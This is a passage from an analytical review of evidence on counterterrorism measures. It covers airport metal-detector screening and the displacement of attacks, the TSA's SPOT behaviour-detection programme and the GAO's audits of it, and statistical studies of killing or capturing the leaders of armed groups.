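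Suppose, in an invented example, that c is −6 and b is 0.3. In the first quarter of screening there are 6 fewer hijackings than there would have been. In the second quarter there is the direct effect of −6 plus 0.3 × (−6) carried over from the first, which makes −7.8. The third quarter gives −6 + 0.3 × (−7.8), or about −8.3. The changes become smaller each time and the total settles at

long-run effect = c / (1 − b) = −6 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ −8.6

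A single event such as an air raid needs a different switch, with z(t) equal to 1 in one quarter and 0 in the others. If a raid causes 10 extra attacks in the same quarter and b is again 0.3, there are 3 extra attacks in the next quarter, then about 1, and soon none. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) call an effect that lasts "continuous" and one that fades "discontinuous". A researcher who chooses the wrong switch can miss a real effect or make a temporary one look permanent.

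The lag helps separate the effect of a policy from the remainder of a wave of hijackings that was already under way. But z(t) still picks up the effect of any other lasting change that began in the same quarter.

### Letting one kind of attack affect another

A group that can no longer get guns onto a plane might take hostages in a building instead. To study this, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, combined the intervention model with a vector autoregression, which has one equation for each kind of attack and puts the past values of every kind into every equation. With only hijackings (H) and kidnappings (K), it looks like this:

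H(t) = a₁ + b₁·H(t − 1) + g₁·K(t − 1) + c₁·z(t) + error

K(t) = a₂ + b₂·K(t − 1) + g₂·H(t − 1) + c₂·z(t) + error

If screening displaces attacks, c₁ is negative and c₂ is positive, meaning that hijackings fall and kidnappings rise when screening begins. The g terms measure any effect of last quarter's attacks of one kind on this quarter's attacks of the other.

Suppose that screening again lowers hijackings by about 8.6 in the long run (with g₁ at zero) and immediately adds 3 kidnappings. If b₂ is 0.3 and hijackings do not affect later kidnappings, kidnappings rise by 3 / 0.7, or about 4.3, in the long run. But if each hijacking leads to an average of 0.2 more kidnappings in the next quarter, perhaps because groups use both in the same campaign, the fall in hijackings reduces that long-run rise to about 1.8. Economists call kinds of attack substitutes if they replace each other and complements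 if they rise and fall together.

Enders and Sandler found strong evidence that hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after metal detectors were installed, but that kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers hold hostages in a building, rose. An earlier paper, *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990), also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds.

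### The pooled estimates for screening

Lum and colleagues pooled the findings on screening separately for hijackings and for everything else:

| Outcome | Change in events per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to 0.998 |

The first interval, unlike the other two, isn't centred on its estimate, so the estimate or one of its bounds is probably a misprint. The estimates are mostly of short-run effects, because the studies often gave too little information to calculate a standard error for the long run.

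The first row shows the best evidence in the review that a counterterrorism measure achieved its immediate purpose. Based on this evidence, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention measures, calls airport screening "Promising" but warns that the results may not apply to current airport security.

The figures in the table don't support the conclusion that about six hijackings turned into about seven attacks of other kinds, or that screening therefore achieved nothing, for several reasons.

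A hijacking can put more than a hundred people at risk for hours or days, while the other attacks range from assassinations to bombings that hurt nobody. A simple count of attacks would record the four hijackings of 11 September 2001 as four events. A government would need to weight attacks by deaths, injuries or another measure of harm to know whether trading hijackings for these other attacks was worthwhile.

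The 6.75 figure is also an average over findings, not a total. If kidnappings, assassinations and bombings had each risen by 6.75, there would have been about 20 extra attacks, which is much worse than the table suggests. But adding the categories together could count some attacks twice, because some of the outcomes overlap. Enders and Sandler's 2000 paper counted incidents with deaths and incidents with injuries, and a bombing that caused either could also appear in another study's count of bombings.

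The findings also mix monthly and quarterly changes, and Landes counted all American hijackings, while the other studies counted transnational terrorism. The last row of the table therefore does not show whether screening made people safer overall.

### Embassies, UN resolutions and the raid on Libya

The same models gave quite different results for other measures, so they don't simply produce a fall in attacks whenever a government does something.

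The United States strengthened security at its embassies from 1976. Lum and colleagues estimated a pooled effect of protecting embassies and diplomats of 0.45 fewer events, with an interval from −2.17 to 1.27, and concluded that the findings did not show these efforts to be effective. The original papers are more favourable. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), in *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies*, found that spending on US embassies had its intended effect but put diplomats from other countries at somewhat greater risk. Enders and Sandler (1993) found that embassy security reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations, a pattern hidden by an average close to zero. This is plausible because fortifying an embassy makes it harder to seize but doesn't protect an ambassador on the way to work.

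United Nations resolutions and conventions had no discernible effect on their own. Lum and colleagues report one exception, a resolution against hijacking that also supported the use of metal detectors. The detectors alone could explain that result.

The United States bombed Libya in April 1986 after Libya was involved in the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque. Lum and colleagues' pooled estimate is an increase of 15.33 attacks in the short run, with an interval from 3.46 to 27.2. Ten of the eleven pooled findings concern the American raid, and the other concerns Israeli retaliation. The temporary increase consisted mainly of threats, minor bombings and incidents without casualties, while hijackings, hostage-taking and attacks that killed people changed much less.

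This is reasonable evidence that the raid provoked a burst of low-level attacks, but not that it led to 15 more deadly ones. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one raid, so it can't show that retaliation always backfires. The evidence for a benefit is weaker. Henry Prunckun and Philip Mohr argued in 1997 that the raid may have reduced attacks on American targets in the long term, but their study did not meet the review's standard. Enders and Sandler found no lasting effect from the raid combined with the two "get tough" laws Congress passed in 1984.

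### Was it the metal detectors?

Hijackings clearly fell in 1973, but universal screening, the agreement with Cuba and the posting of police at checkpoints all began within about six weeks of each other. In quarterly data, the three measures are represented by identical on/off variables, so no statistical method can separate their effects. The studies' estimates of the effect of metal detectors are therefore estimates of the combined effect of all three measures.

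The agreement with Cuba is the most obvious rival explanation for the decline, because Cuba had been the main destination and a hijacker who landed there could now expect prison or a flight home. Porat's *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States* describes how Cuban officials proposed an extradition agreement in the early 1960s and the United States turned it down. If the two governments had signed one then, researchers could have seen its effect before airports had metal detectors.

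However, the agreement probably can't explain most of the fall. The share of hijackers heading for Cuba had already dropped from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, partly because Americans were learning how Cuba treated the ones who arrived. An agreement with Cuba would have done little to deter the other three-quarters.

Some of those other hijackings may have been about to stop anyway. The ransom hijackers who copied Cooper had all failed, and Landes thought that by the end of 1972 the odds were bad enough to discourage any more. Manufacturers had also modified the rear doors of the planes the parachutists used so that the doors would not open in flight, which made jumping much more dangerous regardless of airport screening.

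Success also seems to have encouraged imitation. In a 1986 study cited by Dugan and colleagues, Robert Holden estimated that between 1968 and 1972 each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts in the United States, and each successful one for ransom led to two. If so, a string of failures could have ended the wave without screening. But screening could also have reduced hijackings in a second way, because stopping one would have prevented some imitations.

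Dugan and colleagues made the most thorough later attempt to sort this out. They studied 826 attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985 and modelled the number of days until the next one. Their measure is the hazard, which is roughly the chance of a new attempt on a given day if none has happened since the last. The percentages below convert their coefficients for the 1973 package into changes in the hazard:

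| Type of attempt | Coefficient | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|
| From US airports | −1.598 | −80% |
| From other airports | −0.653 | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | −0.967 | −62% |
| Non-terrorist | −0.996 | −63% |
| Terrorist | −0.644 | −47%, not statistically significant |

Hijacking fell most in the United States, where universal screening began, which is consistent with screening having had an effect. Cuba's 1970 law also seems to have worked. Afterward, the hazard fell by about 39% for hijackings of flights from American airports and by about 34% for hijackings to Cuba.

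The tighter screening of January 1972 applied only to American airports, so any effect should have appeared there. Instead, the estimated hazard of hijacking fell for flights from other countries and rose for American ones. Screening in the United States is unlikely to have prevented hijackings abroad while encouraging them at home. These estimates probably reflect something else that happened around that time, and the same could be true of some of the model's estimates for 1973.

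Hijackings from American airports later rose again, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983 by Dugan and colleagues' count, although the metal detectors were still in place. Landes's data end too early to show this increase.

### Did terrorists switch to other attacks?

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones. If this is right, it is hard to reconcile with the theory that the measures displaced terrorists into other kinds of attack, which requires that terrorists gave up hijacking. Hijackers who only wanted to reach Cuba would not have turned to assassinating diplomats when airports installed metal detectors.

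Dugan and colleagues' evidence that screening had "no effect" on terrorist hijackings is weak. Their estimate for terrorists is a fall of 47%, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from its standard error runs from a fall of 76% to a rise of 17%. It is based on only 123 terrorist hijackings, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. They also tested whether screening affected terrorist and other hijackings differently, and the difference was well within what chance could produce (z = 0.78). Terrorists may have responded to screening less than other hijackers, or about as much.

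The argument for displacement is based on the timing and on which attacks increased. Hijackings fell and other hostage-taking rose, as one would expect if groups wanted hostages and looked for an easier way to take them. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, a summary of Enders's work, groups replaced hijackings one for one with other complex attacks such as kidnappings.

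The data cannot support such an exact ratio. Left-wing groups in Latin America and western Europe carried out many kidnappings and assassinations in the 1970s for reasons that had nothing to do with airports. Because the screening variable switches on in 1973 and stays on, the estimated effect of screening will include part of any such increase. A stronger test would follow individual groups to see whether those that had hijacked planes before 1973 turned to kidnapping more than those that had not. The studies in the review instead counted attacks by type. Some displacement is likely on this evidence, but its size is unknown.

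Later findings on displacement after September 2001 are also mixed. One time-series study of 1968 to 2003, listed in the University of Alabama's *Working Papers > Terrorism*, tested whether attacks shifted towards poor countries that could not afford the new security measures. It found no such shift in general, but did find one for attacks with American casualties. It also found a shift towards the Middle East and Asia. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began in the same period, so better security in rich countries is only one possible reason.

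## Behaviour detection at United States airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at American airports, screened passengers for weapons and also tried to identify dangerous passengers by their behaviour. In October 2003 it began testing a programme for this called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT).

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit of the programme, describes how two officers watch the checkpoint queue and chat briefly with passengers. They assign points for signs of stress, fear or deception that stand out from the behaviour of other people nearby. TSA trained officers to recognise 94 such signs and estimated that assessing an average passenger took less than 30 seconds. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study Final Report Volume II* (2011), the officers add up the points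 in their heads.

A passenger who reaches a set number of points gets a pat-down, a bag search and "casual conversation", which together take about 13 minutes. The officers call the police if the score passes a second threshold or if they find something like a forged passport.

TSA ran a pilot at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but only to see whether airports could operate the programme. It then introduced SPOT at 42 airports in fiscal year 2007. By 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and was spending roughly $200 million a year on the programme, for a total of roughly $900 million since 2007. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, did not hire a contractor to test the method until 2007. The results came out in April 2011, and TSA had already spent about $490 million by the end of fiscal year 2010.

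Earlier research gave little reason to skip testing behaviour detection. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies, which found that people trying to detect deception from behaviour were right 54% of the time on average, barely better than chance. DHS objected that these studies did not resemble an airport. That is a fair reason to run a study in airports, but not to assume that detection would be more accurate there.

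### The validation study

The contractor, the American Institutes for Research, compared two ways of choosing whom to search. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports searched 71,589 passengers whom they were supposed to pick at random and 23,265 whom they picked because of their SPOT scores. The random group shows what officers would find if they ignored behaviour when choosing passengers. The study did not compare airports with and without SPOT, so it could not show whether the programme made flying safer.

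DHS wanted to identify "high-risk" travellers, meaning people knowingly trying to defeat airport security. The study counted four outcomes as signs that a traveller was high-risk. The rates below come from *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis* (Willis, 2011), a statement to Congress by the department's manager for the study. The last column converts the rates into approximate numbers of people.

| Outcome | Rate among random passengers | Number in the random group |
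|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 1 in 10,000 | 7 |
| Fraudulent documents | 1 in 2,000 | 36 |
| Serious prohibited or illegal items, including fraudulent documents | 1 in 750 | 95 |
| Any of these | 1 in 750 | 95 |

Willis reported that SPOT was nine times more likely than random screening to identify a high-risk traveller, with ratios from 4 to 52 depending on the outcome measured. The ratio of 52 is probably for arrests, because it would mean that police arrested about 0.5% of SPOT referrals, close to the 0.6% that GAO found for the next two years. If so, that ratio is based on about seven arrests in the random group, and a few more or fewer would have changed it a lot.

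A ninefold improvement on 1 in 750 is about 1 in 83, so nearly 99% of the passengers whom officers selected for their behaviour had none of the four outcomes. The SPOT group was also smaller than the random group by 50,000 travellers, a difference that depended on how many random passengers officers searched for the study. Willis presented this difference as an advantage of SPOT, saying that officers needed to engage with 50,000 fewer travellers.

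### The auditors' objections

The most serious problem is that the two groups did not have the same chance of being arrested. Random passengers usually started with few points or none, while SPOT passengers had already reached the first threshold. Both groups needed the same score for officers to call the police, so SPOT passengers were much closer to it before the search began. The score therefore helped produce the arrests the study used to validate it.

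The reasons for arrest also differed. In the random group, everyone the police arrested had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited items. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct. Police might have found similar warrants among the random passengers if they had checked as many of them.

This objection doesn't explain the results for documents and prohibited items, where SPOT was still at least four times better. But the officers knew how each passenger had been selected, and they may have searched the randomly selected ones less carefully. For this alone to explain a fourfold difference, they would have had to miss three quarters of what they would normally have found. That seems like a lot, but the study provides no way to check.

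In the study, it was also difficult to separate passengers whom officers referred for signs of stress, fear or deception from those they referred for other reasons. If an officer refers someone because a passport looks odd, and the passport turns out to be forged, the case does not test whether officers can identify offenders by their behaviour.

Passengers' appearance may also have influenced whom officers selected. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, in which security officials followed up more often on passengers chosen for their behaviour than on passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others of similar physical appearance. Researchers could not make the same comparison for SPOT because its database did not record race or gender. Some officers accused colleagues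 of selecting passengers by ethnicity, and TSA fired a manager at Newark after an investigation there.

The sampling was also poor. The contractor had proposed 143 airports, but TSA used 43 whose local officials agreed to take part. TSA also let managers decide when and at which checkpoints to select passengers at random. It added 18 of the 43 airports more than seven months into the study because the random sample was too small. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches. Summer travellers may differ from winter ones. Comparing the two groups within the same airport and month would have reduced this problem.

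At one airport, officers tried to select passengers at random by calling out whatever number came to mind and picking the person at that place in the queue. At others, officials left out types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check for such errors, nine of them in the last two months. Not all of the errors favoured SPOT, because excluding passengers who were unlikely to carry anything illegal would make the random group look riskier and so shrink SPOT's advantage.

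SPOT probably found contraband and forged documents more often than chance, but the size of the advantage is unknown, and the advantage may have had little to do with behaviour. GAO found the study inconclusive but did not show that SPOT failed.

A companion study of individual signs, based on 247,630 earlier SPOT referrals, was even less informative. The referral database let officers enter only eight behaviours per passenger. The contractor reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO reanalysed the data and found 18 such signs, but also found 20 that were more common among passengers without such an outcome.

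GAO took the second number as evidence that officers were looking for behaviour typical of low-risk passengers. That doesn't quite follow, because everyone in the database had already been referred, so a passenger who lacked one sign usually had others instead. A mildly useful sign can seem to indicate low risk in such data because the other signs are stronger. Neither analysis included passengers whom officers had not referred, so neither could show which signs distinguish high-risk travellers from ordinary ones.

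### The department's reply

DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding until TSA had valid evidence. It argued that GAO had introduced errors by using different statistical techniques, and that an outside panel of 12 experts had agreed that SPOT was much better than random screening. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis with the same techniques. The panel had met for one day and had seen neither the data nor the full final report. Several members complained that this made their job harder.

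DHS also said that SPOT was meant to detect fear and stress, and did not specifically try to identify liars or terrorists. But TSA wrote in its strategic plan that behaviour detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". If officers were only looking for nervous people, even perfect accuracy in spotting them would not justify the programme unless nervousness helped to identify attackers.

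Lastly, the department argued that airport security consists of several layers and that removing one could weaken the others. The same argument could be made for any layer, including a useless one. Meanwhile, TSA was using the disputed study to argue for the programme. In a 2012 internal analysis, it relied on the study as evidence that the officers were effective. In another analysis, it assumed they were effective when it recommended 584 more positions, at a cost of about $42 million a year.

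### From smugglers to attackers

The study had to use surrogate outcomes that were common enough to count, such as arrests and forged documents. People planning to attack a plane are so rare that their most likely number among the roughly 95,000 passengers in the two groups was zero.

Success on these outcomes could carry over to attackers if they show the same fear of discovery as the people being caught. A drug smuggler and a bomber both have something to hide from the same officers. But an attacker may have rehearsed, may feel calm or righteous, and may have chosen to travel on genuine documents. A drunk passenger is easy to notice but isn't trying to defeat security. A 2008 review for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, criticised studies that treated catching smugglers or people with warrants as equivalent to catching terrorists.

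TSA could not fill this gap with its own records. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals. They passed about 8,700 of these to the police, who arrested 365 people. Officials said the Federal Air Marshal Service had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for possible links to terrorism, but TSA rarely, if ever, learned the results.

Rarity also limits what a very good method could achieve. Suppose, in an invented example, that one attacker travels among 10 million passengers. Officers have an 80% chance of flagging the attacker and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else:

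expected detections = 1 × 0.80 = 0.8

false alarms = 9,999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

chance that a flagged passenger is the attacker ≈ 0.8 / 100,000.8 ≈ 1 in 125,000

In this example, a flagged passenger is 80 times as likely as a random one to be the attacker, compared with nine times for SPOT. Officers would still search about 125,000 people for every attacker they flagged. The false alarms in the example would take nearly 22,000 hours at 13 minutes each, and twice that in staff time because officers work in pairs.

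That could be justified if it prevented an attack that would kill hundreds of people. But flagging an attacker stops the attack only if the search then finds the weapon or the police find another reason to intervene. And the programme adds protection only against attackers whom the ordinary scanners would have missed.

The ratio also doesn't measure how many high-risk passengers SPOT missed. A method can be nine times better than chance and still miss nearly everyone it is looking for. About 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at SPOT airports in fiscal 2011 and 2012. At a rate of 1 in 750, around 1.7 million of them would have counted as high-risk. If officers made 200,000 referrals at all these airports, over three times the number GAO counted at 49 of them, and 1 in 83 was high-risk, they would have caught about 2,400, or one in 700 of the high-risk passengers. This estimate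 is rough, since officers did not watch every queue and the 1 in 750 rate may be wrong.

### A better study was possible

Attacks are too rare to count at a checkpoint, but that doesn't explain why the study of contraband was late and weak. TSA screened a huge number of passengers and could choose at random whom to search. In August 2010 alone, officers picked 20,561 passengers for the random group. Even with the study's sample sizes, a method only twice as good as random selection would have found about 62 high-risk passengers in the SPOT group, compared with 31 for random selection, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

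The remedies were also simple. A member of the expert panel suggested having some officers select the passengers and others search them. If the searchers didn't know which passengers had been chosen at random, they could not search that group less thoroughly. GAO suggested calling the police for either group only when officers found a serious prohibited or illegal item. TSA could have tried these measures in its 2003 pilot, before it had thousands of officers whose jobs depended on the results.

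Such a study would have shown whether observing behaviour helps officers find contraband, though not whether it helps them find attackers. Failure at the easier task would still have been a good reason not to expand the programme.

### The end of SPOT

In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence for behavioural indicators and its plans to collect more data. TSA submitted a report that August. By then it had spent an estimated $1.5 billion on the programme, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Verification Review of Transportation Security Administration's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques* (2016). TSA had renamed the programme and introduced new performance measures at all 87 remaining airports, but had not fully assessed them. The inspectors planned to audit the programme's effectiveness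 in fiscal 2017.

TSA had also cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gathered 178 sources to support the shorter list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 of these sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them for, and they covered eight of the 36 signs. In another 2017 audit, GAO found that TSA had data on how well its checkpoint scanning, baggage screening and explosives-sniffing dogs worked, but no such data for behaviour detection or air marshals.

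TSA ended the standalone programme in fiscal 2017, although no study had shown that the method failed. The agency began moving about 2,660 officers and $196 million into ordinary screening. Officials told GAO that its 2013 recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier cuts in officer numbers.

The practice continued, with ordinary screeners still able to refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception (GAO, *Aviation Security*, 2019). As of December 2026, TSA does not appear to have published a convincing test of the method or announced that screeners no longer use it. In a later review of possible discrimination at checkpoints, GAO still recommended that TSA collect data on which passengers it referred for additional screening.

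## Strikes on the leaders of armed groups

The study of SPOT could not count attackers because there were almost none. In civil wars, some groups attack every week, and governments have often tried to capture or kill their leaders. Researchers can therefore measure violence itself instead of a surrogate outcome. A few have also found a comparison that is closer to random assignment than most comparisons in counterterrorism research.

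Most of this research is recent. In 2006, Lum and colleagues found no moderately rigorous study of assassinations, although the United States was already relying heavily on assassinations. A 2021 article in TNSR, an American security journal, describes the campaign after September 2001 as overwhelmingly a series of manhunts for al-Qaida's leaders. Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High Profile Targeted Killings*, notes that several studies dealt with the law and ethics of targeted killing instead of its effects.

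### Two predictions

One prediction is that removing a leader weakens a group. The group loses a skilled planner and has to spend time and money finding a successor and keeping that person alive. It should then carry out fewer attacks or fall apart.

The opposite prediction is that strikes increase violence. Members may want revenge, or want to show that the group isn't finished. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2021) examines another possible reason, that leaders often restrain their members. An experienced leader may know that killing civilians loses the group support, while a fighter may care more about loot or promotion. Enforcing restraint requires sending orders and punishing people who ignore them, which makes the leader easier to find. A successor may prefer to stay hidden, which leaves the fighters free to do as they like.

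More attacks don't necessarily mean a stronger group, because a weakened group may replace a few large attacks with many small ones.

### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a group's attacks rise from 10 to 20 to 30 a month, and the government, alarmed by the rise, kills its leader. The next month there are 35 attacks. There might have been 40 without the killing, so it may have reduced attacks even though the number rose. Suppose another group's attacks fall from 30 to 20 to 10 a month because the army is defeating it, and soldiers then capture its leader. The next month there are 5 attacks, but there might have been 5 without the capture.

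Governments choose whom to target and when, which can distort comparisons of violence before and after a strike. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), suspected that the United States was increasing its strikes in Pakistan because militants there were growing stronger. If so, a before-and-after comparison would make the strikes appear to cause the violence that had prompted them.

Comparing groups that lost leaders with groups that did not is a weak test of whether strikes work, because the groups may have already differed before the strikes. Governments may try hardest to target the most dangerous groups, or may find the leaders of the weakest groups easiest to reach.

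### Failed attempts as a comparison group

Jones and Olken, in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), used a better comparison to study national leaders. They collected assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004, and compared the attempts that succeeded with those that failed. In both cases somebody was trying to kill the leader, so the countries were probably in similar kinds of trouble. Whether the leader died often depended on luck. The basic estimate is

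effect = average outcome after successful attempts − average outcome after failed attempts

Suppose that 40 of 100 attempts succeed, and that the conflict ends within a year of 14 of the successes (35%) and 6 of the 60 failures (10%). The estimated effect of success is then a 25-percentage-point increase in the chance that the conflict ends within a year.

Jones and Olken found that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. Their results are about states, so they don't show what happens when a terrorist group loses its leader, but other researchers have borrowed their method.

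The method requires that an attempt's success be close to chance and unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome being studied, though the attempts themselves need not be random. This fails if stronger governments both hit their targets more often and win more wars, or if a collapsing group can no longer protect its leader. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the conditions that preceded successful and failed attempts.

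Studies that compare successful strikes with failed ones also need a reliable record of the failures. Failures that go unreported at random only make the estimate less precise, but the estimate will be biased if reporters miss mainly the failures that came before a change in the violence.

A failed attempt is also different from no attempt. If failed attempts enrage people and cause more violence, successful ones will look effective by comparison even if they achieve nothing.

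### Leaders of insurgencies

Johnston applied the method to governments fighting insurgents, armed groups that use guerrilla tactics against a state. He searched English-language news for attempts to remove a group's top leader and confirmed each one with at least one more source. He found 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, which he dates to 1975–2003. Governments killed or captured the leader in 46 of the attempts (39%).

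Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt on a leader succeeded than in a year when one failed (95% confidence interval about 12 to 43). The government was 32 points more likely to win (about 18 to 46). Both intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors. These are large effects, since an average campaign had about a 9% chance of ending in any given year.

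To check whether failed attempts were causing the difference, Johnston also compared years with attempts to similar years without any. Campaigns were about 28 percentage points more likely to end in years with a successful attempt than in similar years with no attempt. They were one to three points less likely to end in years with a failed attempt, but this difference was not statistically significant. These results give little support to the idea that failures made matters worse, though the comparison assumes that the matched years were similar in every way that mattered.

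The results for violence are less stable. The table converts his coefficients into percentage differences between years with successful and failed attempts:

| Outcome | Basic model | Adding type of attempt and region | Also adding the previous year's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −54%, not significant | −86% | −81% |
| Attacks | +24%, not significant | −52% | −81% |

If success were pure chance, these additions would usually make the estimates more precise without changing them much, although in a sample of about 100 campaign-years, chance differences between the two groups can still change an estimate. But success also depended on the type of attempt, and success rates ranged from 29% to 64% across the four main types. The estimates for ending campaigns hardly changed, so the evidence that removing a leader reduces attacks is weaker than the evidence that it helps to end campaigns.

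Johnston compared successful and failed attempts on six characteristics, including wealth, democracy and the height of the terrain. The clearest difference was in population, which was typically about twice as large in the countries where attempts succeeded (p = 0.07). Eleven of the 46 removals were in India, which probably explains much of the difference. The comparison didn't include how violent the campaign was or whether the government was already winning.

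That omission matters because a group's defeat can lead to the loss of its leader, as well as result from it. Johnston's list of removals includes Velupillai Prabhakaran of the Tamil Tigers, whom the Sri Lankan army killed in 2009, in the last days of a war it had almost won. His case may not be in the main estimates because it happened after 2003. Johnston also found that campaigns ended more often in years when governments killed a leader, but not noticeably more often in years when they captured one. Killing a leader may damage a group more than capturing one, but the same pattern would appear if some leaders died in final offensives.

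### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Rigterink studied American drone strikes in the tribal areas of Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Her results point in the opposite direction.

She started with 443 reports of individual strikes collected by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In 137 of these, the target was a named person whom the reports called a leader. She suspected that officials exaggerated the importance of people they had killed, so she checked the names against profiles of militant groups that researchers at Stanford had compiled independently. Only 45 strikes targeted someone the profiles also described as a leader. Of those, 15 killed their target and 30 missed. Another database that earlier researchers used recorded no unsuccessful strikes on leaders between 2012 and 2015, which would have left them without a comparison group for those years.

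Her data covered thirteen groups, but only five had leaders among the 45 targets. She used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a group's monthly attacks after a hit with the change after a miss. The model controlled for permanent differences between groups and for anything that affected all of them in the same month. The monthly control was necessary because the average hit came about two years later than the average miss, and the number of attacks was rising over the same period.

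Groups carried out more attacks after a drone strike hit their leader than after one missed. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when attacks were 48%, 70% and 53% higher. Groups averaged about seven attacks a month after a miss, compared with roughly ten to twelve after a hit in those three months. The two sets of groups had shown no clear difference in the six months before the strikes. The misses themselves had no detectable effect.

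The result depends heavily on which al-Qaida attacks are included. Rigterink included those by all of its branches, and the ones in Iraq, the Arabian Peninsula and North Africa carried out 1,792 of the 1,849 attacks she counted. When she included only the central organisation and the branch in the Indian subcontinent, the increase disappeared. The monthly estimates ranged from −8% to +20%, and none was significant.

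She included the other branches because some of their leaders spent time in the tribal areas, al-Qaida's central leaders tried to control them, and the United States wanted the strikes to disrupt the whole network. But Iraq and Yemen had their own wars, so violence there had many other causes. In Pakistan and Afghanistan, attacks did not rise significantly in any month after a hit. The main finding is therefore mostly about whether a death in Pakistan changes what distant affiliates do, and that link is uncertain.

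The evidence that leaders had lost control is suggestive. After hits, groups carried out more attacks on civilians and more attacks that nobody claimed, as one would expect if fighters were acting without permission. The groups also fought each other more often, though this was rare. But claimed attacks and attacks on military targets also increased, which is consistent with revenge or a show of strength.

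Rigterink also found larger increases in groups with strong central control, where a leader's death should loosen control most. Only al-Qaida and the Afghan Taliban were in this category. The Taliban had one hit and one miss, so this result also comes mainly from al-Qaida.

### Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not

The political scientist Jenna Jordan used a different method in *When Heads Roll* (2009), examining 298 cases of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004 and checking whether the group was still active two years later. She found that losing a leader rarely made a group collapse and could even help it survive, and that older groups were especially resilient. Rigterink lists Jordan's 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, among the studies that found no effect or a harmful one.

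In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Price studied how long groups lasted. He collected data on 207 groups that were active between 1970 and 2008 and had generally carried out at least four attacks, one of them deadly. He counted a group as finished if it went two years without an attack. The data included 204 cases in which a government killed or captured a leader.

A group that lasts longer has more chances to lose a leader, so simply comparing lifespans would be misleading. Price instead modelled the hazard, here the yearly chance that a surviving group ends. He counted a group as having lost its leader only from the year of the loss. Its hazard was then 3.6 to 6.7 times as high as that of a group that had not lost its leader, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

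In another model, the effect was strongest for young groups. Losing a leader multiplied the hazard by 8.8 in a group's first year and by about half that after ten years, and may have had no effect after twenty. This agrees with Jordan's finding that older groups are harder to break. Johnston instead found a larger effect in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years, but he had only 27 observations of them.

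Price's model accounts for when in a group's life it lost its leader, but not for why a government caught one leader and not another. A capable police force may catch leaders and also break up groups in other ways. Price controlled for national income per person as a rough measure of a state's capability, and acknowledged that it was imperfect. It can't capture, for example, a sudden improvement in intelligence about one group. His estimates could therefore be much too high.

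### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result of losing a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | Successful and failed attempts | End of the campaign in the same year | More likely |
| Rigterink | Drone hits and misses | Attacks in the next six months | More attacks, if all al-Qaida branches count |
| Jordan (2009) | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | Survival for two years | No more likely to collapse |
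| Price | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | Yearly chance of ending | Higher |

Price attributes part of his disagreement with Jordan to her two-year limit, which he considers too strict. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because he also found a higher hazard when he assumed the effect lasted only two years, or only one. Differences in their choice of groups and statistical models probably matter too.

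The studies also defined "leader" differently. Johnston and Price counted only people at the very top. In Rigterink's data, only two of the fifteen people killed had ever been first in command of their group, according to the Stanford profiles. Killing a senior commander may provoke the others without removing the person who holds the group together.

Some of these results could be true at the same time, because they measure different outcomes. Suppose a group carries out 10 attacks a month. After its leader dies, it carries out 15 a month for six months and then collapses, for a total of 90. If the leader had lived, it would have continued at the old rate for three years, for a total of 360. A study of the first six months would find a 50% increase in attacks, and a study of survival would find that the group ended early. Nobody has shown that this happened in Pakistan, but the example shows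 that Rigterink's finding, even if correct, would not refute Price's.

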